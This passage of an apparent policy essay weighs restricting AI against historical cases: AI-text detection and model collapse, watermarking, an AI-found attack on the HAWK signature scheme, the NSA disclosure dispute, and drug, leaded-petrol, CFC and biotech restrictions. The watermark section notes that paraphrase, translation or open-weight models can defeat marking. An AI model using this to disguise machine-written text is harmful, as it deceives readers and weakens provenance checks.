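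The marketing company Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reported in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that AI wrote about half of new articles by late 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with AI. Correcting for both errors lowers a measured 50% only to about 48%. The sample is a bigger problem, because many news sites block Common Crawl. The count also gives unread articles the same weight as popular ones.

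### Why nobody can sort it afterwards

An estimate for a large collection can be accurate even if nobody can classify the individual texts. Suppose an archivist wants to remove AI-written abstracts from a collection in which they make up 13.5%, using a detector with the error rates that Graphite measured. The detector would flag about 17% of the collection, and about a fifth of the flagged abstracts would have been written by people. In practice it would probably do worse, since many scientists write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to polish it, and it is unclear whether those abstracts count as AI-written.

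The words that signal AI use also change. Geng and Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became less common in abstracts soon after researchers publicly identified it as a sign of AI use. People also pick up phrases from chatbots, so a word that identified AI text in 2024 may no longer do so by 2030.

### Model collapse

Some researchers feared that AI-written text would ruin later models. Language models learn from text on the web, so a new model partly learns from the output of older ones. When this happens repeatedly, models can lose variety and accuracy, which is called model collapse.

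When models train on text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it can never learn that the village exists. Real models also make errors, which later models learn.

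Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

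Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that nobody deletes the old web each time a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, they compared replacing the data in every round with adding new data to the old. They could solve a simple case, linear regression, exactly. If *E* is the error of the first model, which learns only from real data, the error of the *n*th model is

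*n* × *E* if each round replaces the data, and

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E* if the data accumulate.

The tenth model's error is therefore 10*E* with replacement and about 1.55*E* with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64*E*, because each new batch is a smaller share of the training data. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

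Later work mostly supports this reply. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample, since developers cannot train on everything ever written. The models deteriorated slowly. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, though their proof concerns simple statistical models and assumes that nobody filters out the bad data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models. When the models had a lot of data, they learned five to ten times faster from a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text than from ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style passages that AI had written from scratch gave worse results, which is consistent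 with the warnings about collapse.

Model collapse is a poor argument for having banned chatbots, because developers can avoid most of it by keeping old human-written text and choosing synthetic text carefully. The loss of evidence about people is more lasting. A linguist in 2040 studying how English changed after 2022, or a historian studying what ordinary people thought about a war, will not be able to assume that a person wrote a given product review or forum post. Copies of the web dated before ChatGPT will remain reliable, but they contain nothing about later events.

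### What marking can still do

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green words. Someone with the key can later count the green words, which make up about 50% of ordinary text. The chance that an ordinary passage is at least 65% green is less than one in 50,000 for 200 words but about 13% for 20 words, so the method does not work on short messages.

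Watermarking can have little effect on the quality of a chatbot's answers. Dathathri and colleagues at Google tested a watermark on about 20 million chatbot responses in 2024, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. OpenAI also developed a watermark for ChatGPT but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. A rule requiring all providers to watermark their text would have removed this disadvantage.

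The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, except where a tool only helps with standard editing. China has required labels since September 2025. Such rules can keep much future AI text distinguishable from human writing, but they cannot mark text that is already published. Paraphrasing or translation can weaken a watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a person wrote a text, though the presence of one is good evidence that a model did.

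This was a good case for a narrow prohibition at the start. A rule against offering a large hosted chatbot without a watermark would have burdened users little and preserved information that nobody can now recover. But few people foresaw in 2022 how much text chatbots would produce, and watermarking methods were still new.

### HAWK: a weakness found in time

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message or issued a software update. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's signature schemes. They entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes candidates so that experts can attack them before anyone relies on them. On 14 May 2026 HAWK became one of nine schemes to reach the third round, according to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp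 Candidates* (2026).

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the result on 28 July. The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. They could decide so quickly partly because they had known about the attack for at least four weeks.

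Nobody had to replace HAWK, because it had not been deployed. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but it would then be too inefficient to compete. Other researchers had come close to the same attack, and a person reached similar results later that week, so keeping Claude away from cryptography would probably have only delayed the discovery. If the delay had lasted until after HAWK was adopted, the weakness would have been much harder to deal with.

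Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing its new cryptographic standards. Green adds that this would not hold if AI undermined all the mathematical problems the new schemes depend on.

### Weaknesses in systems already in use

In its July announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that people already relied on. The question may no longer have been hypothetical by then. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

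On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that governments' deadlines for switching run to 2035. The new methods have to reach browsers, bank systems, phones and equipment that may be hard to update, and both ends of a connection have to support them.

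Even a complete replacement cannot protect old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to read later, in a passage that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacement takes *y* years and a working attack arrives in *z* years, some secrets are exposed whenever

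*x* + *y* > *z*.

A hospital may have to keep its records secret for ten years. If it finishes switching encryption schemes in 2035, about nine years from now, an attack at any time in the next 19 years could expose records that should still be secret. If it finishes in one year, that period shrinks to 11 years. The period cannot shrink below ten years, because someone may have already copied the records the hospital sent last week. Signatures carry less of this risk, since a forger gains little from breaking a scheme that everyone has stopped accepting.

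The NSA also wants operators to build in crypto-agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the system (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This is an exit plan for encryption, and it would make the next discovery easier to deal with.

| Question | Unmarked AI text | Weakness in HAWK | Weaknesses in cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|---|
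| How fast could someone stop it? | A provider can quickly start marking new output. Nobody can quickly find the old text. | The designers withdrew HAWK within a day of publication, after at least four weeks' private notice. | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own systems by mid-2027. Some government deadlines run to 2035. |
| How completely? | Archives can remove obvious cases, but mixed and edited texts remain. | Completely, since nobody had deployed it. | Some old equipment may never get an update, and copied messages stay vulnerable. |
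| At whose cost? | Readers and researchers have to filter, and detectors wrongly flag some human authors. | The designers lost their candidate. | Every organisation that uses the old methods has to replace them. |
| What harm remained? | The written record since 2022 is less reliable as evidence about people. | Users suffered none. | Adversaries may eventually read what they have collected. |

### The dispute over a pause

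On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei's sources also described a request to pause, but he could not establish whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

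In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

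The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust cryptographic systems because experts have tried for decades to break them, and that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument also depends on outside experts being able to examine the methods openly, which they cannot do while the methods stay secret.

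Whether a pause helps depends on how likely theft is. Suppose defenders need 24 months to replace a system after a warning, and a hostile government would find the weakness by itself in 18 months. If a laboratory finds it now and warns them, the system is exposed for six months. If the laboratory first pauses for six months, the warning comes later and the exposure lasts 12. But if a spy steals the discovery after three months, the exposure lasts 21. With a probability of theft *q*, continuing the research leads to an average exposure of

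6 + 15*q* months,

which is less than 12 as long as *q* is below 40%. This assumes that a pause would prevent theft entirely, which is generous to the pause, because a spy could still steal earlier findings.

The calculation applies to weaknesses that defenders do not yet know about. Once the NSA has told everyone to replace a method, improving an attack on it tells defenders little beyond how urgent the replacement is, and it makes any theft more damaging. A narrow pause on that work would be sensible. Extending the pause to work on attacks against the new standards would be a mistake, because a flaw in those standards is easiest to fix before the world has finished adopting them.

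Disclosure can proceed in stages, as Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 did. A laboratory can tell the designers first, then governments and affected companies, then announce that a weakness exists, and publish the method only after people have replaced the system. It can stop at any stage but cannot go back to an earlier one. Even a vague announcement reveals some information. Within a day of the NSA's warning, outside experts were publishing guesses about which methods the companies had weakened, and Ducas says that finding the right direction is usually harder than the last step. The agency had to accept that risk because organisations were unlikely to hurry to replace their encryption unless told that something was wrong.

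## Product withdrawals: thalidomide, Vioxx, leaded petrol and CFCs

Replacing weakened encryption means giving up something widely used, as manufacturers and governments have had to do with many physical products that turned out to be harmful. The best-documented examples include the medicines thalidomide and Vioxx, leaded petrol, and the industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). All four eventually left the general market, but this took from four years to almost a century, and much of the harm outlasted the products.

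### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. The drug also relieved morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free packets for pregnant patients. The evidence of its safety came from tests on rodents.

Doctors were reporting newborns with malformations by 1959, but nobody yet connected them with thalidomide. An early warning about the drug itself came at the end of 1960, when a British doctor, Leslie Florence, wrote to the British Medical Journal about adults who had taken it for between eight months and two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that these patients had tingling feet and hands, cold limbs and cramps, and that the symptoms subsided when they stopped taking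 the drug.

In November 1961 the German geneticist Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that month, and it was off the market in most other countries by the end of 1962. *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of injured children at more than 10,000.

Thalidomide stops an embryo's arms and legs from forming if the mother takes it between about day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. The birth follows nearly eight months later. This delay helped to hide the cause, and women who had taken the drug just before its withdrawal gave birth to injured children until the summer of 1962.

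The United States did not approve thalidomide in those years. An American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, and Florence's letter added to her doubts. Reports of nerve damage helped keep the drug off the American market before anyone knew about the birth defects, although they did not stop sales in Britain. A few American children were still born with the same injuries, because the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for testing.

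Thalidomide returned to use after a doctor reported in 1965 that it was effective against a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998, and later for a blood cancer. American doctors, pharmacies and patients must register, and women who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests and contraception. Brazil also allowed the drug for leprosy, and doctors there have seen more babies injured by it. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* examines where the country's controls fall short.

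The first generation of thalidomide survivors is now in its sixties. Up to 87% have differences in their arms or hands, according to *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy*, and many also have damaged eyes, ears or internal organs. The withdrawal and later controls could not undo this harm.

### Vioxx

In May 1999, the American company Merck launched Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR by giving 8,076 arthritis patients either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel injuries, but its users had more heart attacks. No patients took a placebo, so the researchers could suggest that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had not harmed it.

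Other signs of danger existed by then. Researchers who later searched European health records found that by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks among Vioxx users were about 4.5 times as frequent as expected (confidence interval 2.8 to 6.7; *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). At two Boston hospitals, inpatient stays for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while both Vioxx and a similar drug, celecoxib, were on sale, according to *The Tell-Tale Heart*. Looking back, these researchers knew which drug and injury to look for, whereas a safety officer in 2000 would have had to pick out this combination from thousands.

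*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes documents from later lawsuits which showed that Merck had also manipulated trial data to play down the risks of Vioxx. The published results of one trial left out some patients who had died.

An FDA advisory committee first discussed Vioxx's heart risk almost two years after the drug's approval, and in 2002 the agency added a warning to the label. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning the results of another trial, APPROVe, which compared the drug with a placebo. A protective effect of naproxen therefore could not explain the extra heart attacks.

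More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. The APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies the two figures to get a possible 1.3 million worldwide. That is probably too high, because patients in the trial could take the drug for three years, while many ordinary users took it for only weeks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated about 120,000 for the United States alone.

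Withdrawing Vioxx ended the excess of heart attacks in Boston within a month. But many people had already died from them, and survivors were left with damaged hearts.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound made petrol burn more smoothly, and companies were selling leaded petrol by 1923. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. Doctors warned that exhaust fumes would harm the public too. Sales in the United States stopped in 1925 and resumed in 1926, after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban.

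By 1925, some doctors clearly saw the problems that Croy calls unforeseeable in 1908. Leaded petrol was still easy to give up then because few engines depended on it. The committee had found too little proof of harm to the public, and proof of slow poisoning takes years to collect. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, according to the UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

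The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. But 117 countries still used it in 2002, when UNEP and its partners started a campaign to end its use. They helped pay for refinery upgrades and overcame resistance from fuel dealers and lead producers. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol in cars, ran out in July 2021, nearly a century after doctors first warned about it. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

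UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The estimate depends on many assumptions about how lead affects the heart, but even a tenth of it would mean more than 120,000 deaths for each year of delay. Lead is an element and does not break down, so the lead that cars deposited in soil and dust is still there. People who breathed it as children cannot recover the lost brain development, which some studies put at five to ten IQ points.

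### CFCs

Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, which manufacturers began selling for refrigerators around 1930. They were safer than the gases they replaced because they did not catch fire or poison people. Companies later used them in air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise high into the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had settled what caused the loss. The original treaty required only cuts, but governments tightened it repeatedly as evidence came in. Rich countries had to end almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

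The gases leave the atmosphere slowly. CFC-12, a common type, has a lifetime of more than 100 years, so natural processes remove about 1% of the stock each year. The amount in the air keeps rising until emissions fall below that 1%, which is why emissions dropped sharply from the late 1980s but concentrations of chlorine and bromine began to fall only around 2000. Even if all emissions of a gas with a 100-year lifetime stopped today, the share left after 50 years would be

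e^(−50/100) ≈ 0.61,

or 61%.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. Chemical plants are still allowed to use some ozone-destroying substances as raw materials, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites research that leaks could delay recovery by up to a decade. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and says it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

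Monitoring stations also detected unexpected emissions of another type of CFC, CFC-11, because someone had broken the ban. Researchers traced at least half of these emissions to one region, and the emissions from there later fell substantially. WMO still cannot tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

| Question | Thalidomide | Vioxx | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast could someone stop it? | Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany in the month of Lenz's warning, four years after launch. | Merck took about a week after APPROVe, but more than four years after the first results of VIGOR. | The last country stopped almost a century after the first warnings. | Legal production for most uses ended 36 years after the 1974 warning. |
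| How completely? | It left most markets by 1962, then returned for limited uses. | Merck ended sales worldwide. | Cars no longer use it, but some aircraft do. | Some illegal production followed, and old equipment still leaks. |
| At whose cost? | Patients had to use other sedatives, and Grünenthal lost a best-selling drug. | Merck lost a major product and later paid $4.85 billion to settle most US lawsuits. | Refiners and governments paid for upgrades. | Manufacturers had to redesign products, and their customers paid part of the cost. |
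| What harm remained? | More than 10,000 children had been injured. | Survivors of heart attacks and strokes had lasting injuries. | Lead remains in soil, and exposed children suffered permanent damage. | The ozone layer will need decades to recover. |

### 462 withdrawn medicines

Famous cases may not be typical. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records and medical literature for medicines that companies or authorities had withdrawn over suspected side effects. Almost all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

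| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Medicines launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| From first reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| From launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delay between report and withdrawal varied widely around the six-year figure. It was a year or less for a quarter of the medicines and 15 years or more for another quarter. Among medicines launched after 1960, the time from launch to first report became shorter, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Onakpoya and colleagues put this down to the difficulty of establishing cause and to inconsistent enforcement.

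Even the apparent improvement may be overstated, because a medicine launched in 2005 could appear in the data only if it was withdrawn within about eight years. Recent launches with slower withdrawals are therefore missing. The review also leaves out harmful medicines still on the market, for which the delay is still growing.

Only 43 of the medicines (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide. Another 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country, and the remaining 240 in two or more. Onakpoya and colleagues lacked data on where each medicine was approved, so some of the 179 may never have been sold elsewhere. But withdrawals were significantly less common in Africa than on other continents. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* shows that governments may even keep recommending a medicine that others have withdrawn.

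Regulators usually acted on weak evidence. For 330 of the 462 withdrawn medicines (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports or similar studies, in which doctors describe patients who fell ill after taking the drug. That share fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008. A government that waited for a large controlled study before withdrawing an AI system would therefore be requiring stronger evidence than medicines regulators have usually had. Because case reports are weak evidence, some of the withdrawn medicines may have been safe enough to keep.

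### What made some withdrawals faster

Merck made all the world's Vioxx, so one decision could end the supply. Leaded petrol came from refineries in more than 100 countries, and each government had to act separately. CFCs fell in between, because a fairly small number of chemical companies produced most of them. This made a treaty easier to enforce, but the gases were inside refrigerators in homes everywhere.

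Withdrawing a product is also easier when a substitute exists. Vioxx patients could go back to older painkillers the same day, whereas refineries needed new equipment to make petrol without lead. When governments began to restrict CFCs, manufacturers had no good replacement for many uses. WMO credits the Montreal Protocol with stimulating the development of replacements, so a substitute is sometimes missing because there is no rule yet. The main replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase some of those down too.

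Thalidomide probably injured far fewer people than Vioxx, but doctors recognised its effects more easily. Babies are so rarely born without arms that doctors notice a handful of cases in one city. Heart attacks are common in the older people who take arthritis drugs, so a doctor whose patient had one would seldom blame a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and explains that reporting systems are especially poor at detecting a rise in a common illness.

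The burden of proof mattered most before anyone understood the harm. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market because the company had to satisfy her. Critics of leaded petrol had to prove that it endangered the public, and in 1926 they could not. Vioxx had already passed its review by 2000, so doubts that might have delayed its approval in 1998 were not enough to end sales.

Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because the products differ in too many ways. But Vioxx had a single maker and ready substitutes, and its withdrawal still came more than four years after the first VIGOR results. Recognising and proving the danger took almost all of that time.

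### Drug licensing as a default ban

Most countries prohibit the sale of a new medicine until a regulator licenses it, which requires sufficient evidence that its benefits outweigh its harms. Every new drug is therefore prohibited by default, and regulators lift the prohibition for one drug at a time based on evidence. By contrast, the maker of a dedicated sexual deepfake tool cannot get the EU's ban on such tools lifted by showing that its product has benefits.

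Under the American law of 1938, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to raise new objections repeatedly to keep thalidomide off the market. After the disaster, Congress changed the law in 1962 so that companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Because a drug that doesn't work can't justify any risk, the new law also required companies to prove that their drugs work.

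A drug licence covers particular uses, so thalidomide could return for leprosy while remaining forbidden for morning sickness. This limit also lets regulators judge benefits and harms, because they are assessing a known dose for a known disease.

Patients who die while a useful medicine awaits its licence are much harder to count than patients whom a drug has injured. Licensing also misses dangers that are rare or slow. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers a certain injury. The true risk could easily be 1 in 1,000, because the chance of seeing no cases would then be

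0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If 80 million people then took the drug, 80,000 would be injured. Larger trials would reduce this risk, but they would cost more and make patients wait longer for the drug. Regulators accept some uncertainty partly because they can withdraw a drug later.

Regulators seldom have to withdraw drugs they have approved. Onakpoya and colleagues cite withdrawal rates of under 2% for new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, and 3% for products approved in Canada and the United States between 1992 and 2011. These low rates suggest that licensing screens out most of the worst products, though they may also mean that regulators leave some harmful drugs on the market.

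### How far the comparison with AI goes

Once Merck stopped supplying Vioxx, most patients would have used up their pills within weeks, even if they had ignored the news. Patients also could not copy the pills, so Merck had to manufacture every dose that hurt someone, and closing its production lines limited the damage. A developer cannot limit the damage from published model weights in this way, because people can keep using and copying them without the developer.

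CFCs are a closer match for published weights, because both persist for decades after their maker loses control of them. But the atmosphere removes a little of the gas every year, while stored weights do not decay. Making more CFCs also takes a factory, and monitoring stations can detect the emissions from far away. Someone who copies a model and runs it on a private machine leaves no comparable trace. However, an old model may become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it could exploit, whereas a molecule of CFC-12 destroys ozone as effectively in 2060 as it did in 1990.

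A hosted model is more like a drug from a single maker, but it is easier to withdraw because its users have no leftover supply at home. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers lost access in an evening. The provider's logs can also reveal some problems that a drug company would learn of only from doctors' reports, but the Vioxx documents show why a regulator should not depend on the company to interpret the logs.

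Shutting down an AI system quickly removes only the shortest part of the delay between its release and its withdrawal. For medicines launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the first report of harm typically came four years after launch, and the first withdrawal three years after that. A chatbot that slowly made its users lonelier would add to an already common problem, as Vioxx did with heart attacks, and the harm might take just as long to notice. A chatbot that gave dangerous instructions to thousands of people would be easier to detect.

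Medicines licensing would have to change to suit hosted models. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour in a single update, so regulators would have to specify which changes require new tests. Since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, a regulator could license it for particular tasks, such as reading medical scans, or test only for a few severe dangers and correct other problems later. The provider of a hosted model can also limit access to registered users, which allows controls like those on thalidomide.

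The cases also differ in whether the product harms its users or other people. A patient who hears that a painkiller causes heart attacks has a good reason to stop taking it, so publicity helps reduce its use. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack other people has no such reason, and news that the model is good at hacking may attract more criminals. Drivers similarly had little reason of their own to give up leaded petrol, since their exhaust mostly exposed other people to the lead.

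Regulators can withdraw a medicine that proves harmful after licensing, but for published weights they have to rely on the test before release. Suppose a regulator approved 100 open-weight models with an error rate of 3%, the share of approved drugs later withdrawn in Canada and the United States. Three harmful models would be in circulation, and the regulator could not withdraw any of them.

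## Technologies restricted before use

Recombinant DNA, blinding laser weapons, mirror bacteria and Golden Rice each presented scientists and governments with the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easy to change but evidence about it is scarce. The four cases differ in which activities people restricted, who could enforce the restriction, what people could learn while following it, and how they could lift it.

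### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different sources, often to put a gene from one species into another. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumours in some rodents, and colleagues worried that escaped bacteria might spread it among people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and combining bacterial DNA with the DNA of animal viruses. The technique was barely a year old, and Russo calls the response remarkably swift in *The Scientist*.

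The request for a pause had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded containment. Under the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the precautions depended on the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed special rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few, such as experiments with genes from highly dangerous germs, remained off limits.

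The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modeled its 1976 guidelines on the Asilomar rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. It did so in the early 1980s against Martin Cline, a doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but many followed them.

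Scientists could test the main fear without taking the feared risk. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put the genes of a virus that easily infects mice into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-security laboratory. The mice hardly ever became infected with the virus. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

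The rules delayed some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required a level of containment it could not get in the United States. The company Genentech made it first by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not cover. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the pause itself lasted only seven months, and American patients could buy the new insulin by the end of 1982.

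The Asilomar compromise depended on weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped, so the safeguard stayed with the organism. Filtering training data is the closest equivalent among the safeguards for published AI models.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines after almost 50 years. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards to human health, whether or not anyone has altered the organism's genes, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It would also apply to privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money, which would close part of the enforcement gap.

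### Blinding laser weapons

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the early 1990s several countries had also developed lasers that could blind soldiers. Even a weak beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The United States opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in January 1995. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate Michael Matheson, who thought a ban's interference with legitimate military lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the United States accepted a narrower text. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that governments adopted this text on 13 October 1995 at a review conference in Vienna. The Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, called it the first since 1868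 on a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if the weapon also has other functions. It defines permanent blindness as a severe, uncorrectable loss of vision with no prospect of recovery. Countries may still use lasers to find targets, disable cameras and sensors, or dazzle people temporarily. The ban does not cover accidental blinding, although armies must take all feasible precautions against it. The protocol does not mention research or production, so a country can study and even build blinding lasers without breaking it.

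The ban seems to have held. More than 100 countries have joined, the Pentagon cancelled a portable laser that could have blinded soldiers, and nobody has confirmed widespread use of purpose-built blinding weapons in any war since. Less harmful incidents continue. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some Filipino crew members with a laser, and China replied that it had used a harmless device to measure distance.

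It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the protocol. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, so they lost little by giving up the weapon. No inspectors check compliance, and each country is responsible for its own forces. A government can also describe a suspicious device as a rangefinder. The EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools has a similar weakness where it depends on a system's intended purpose.

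A country can leave the protocol with one year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it must wait until the fighting stops. Countries also meet regularly to review the treaty. An outright mistake would therefore be easy to correct, but no government seems to have argued that the ban was a mistake.

### Mirror bacteria

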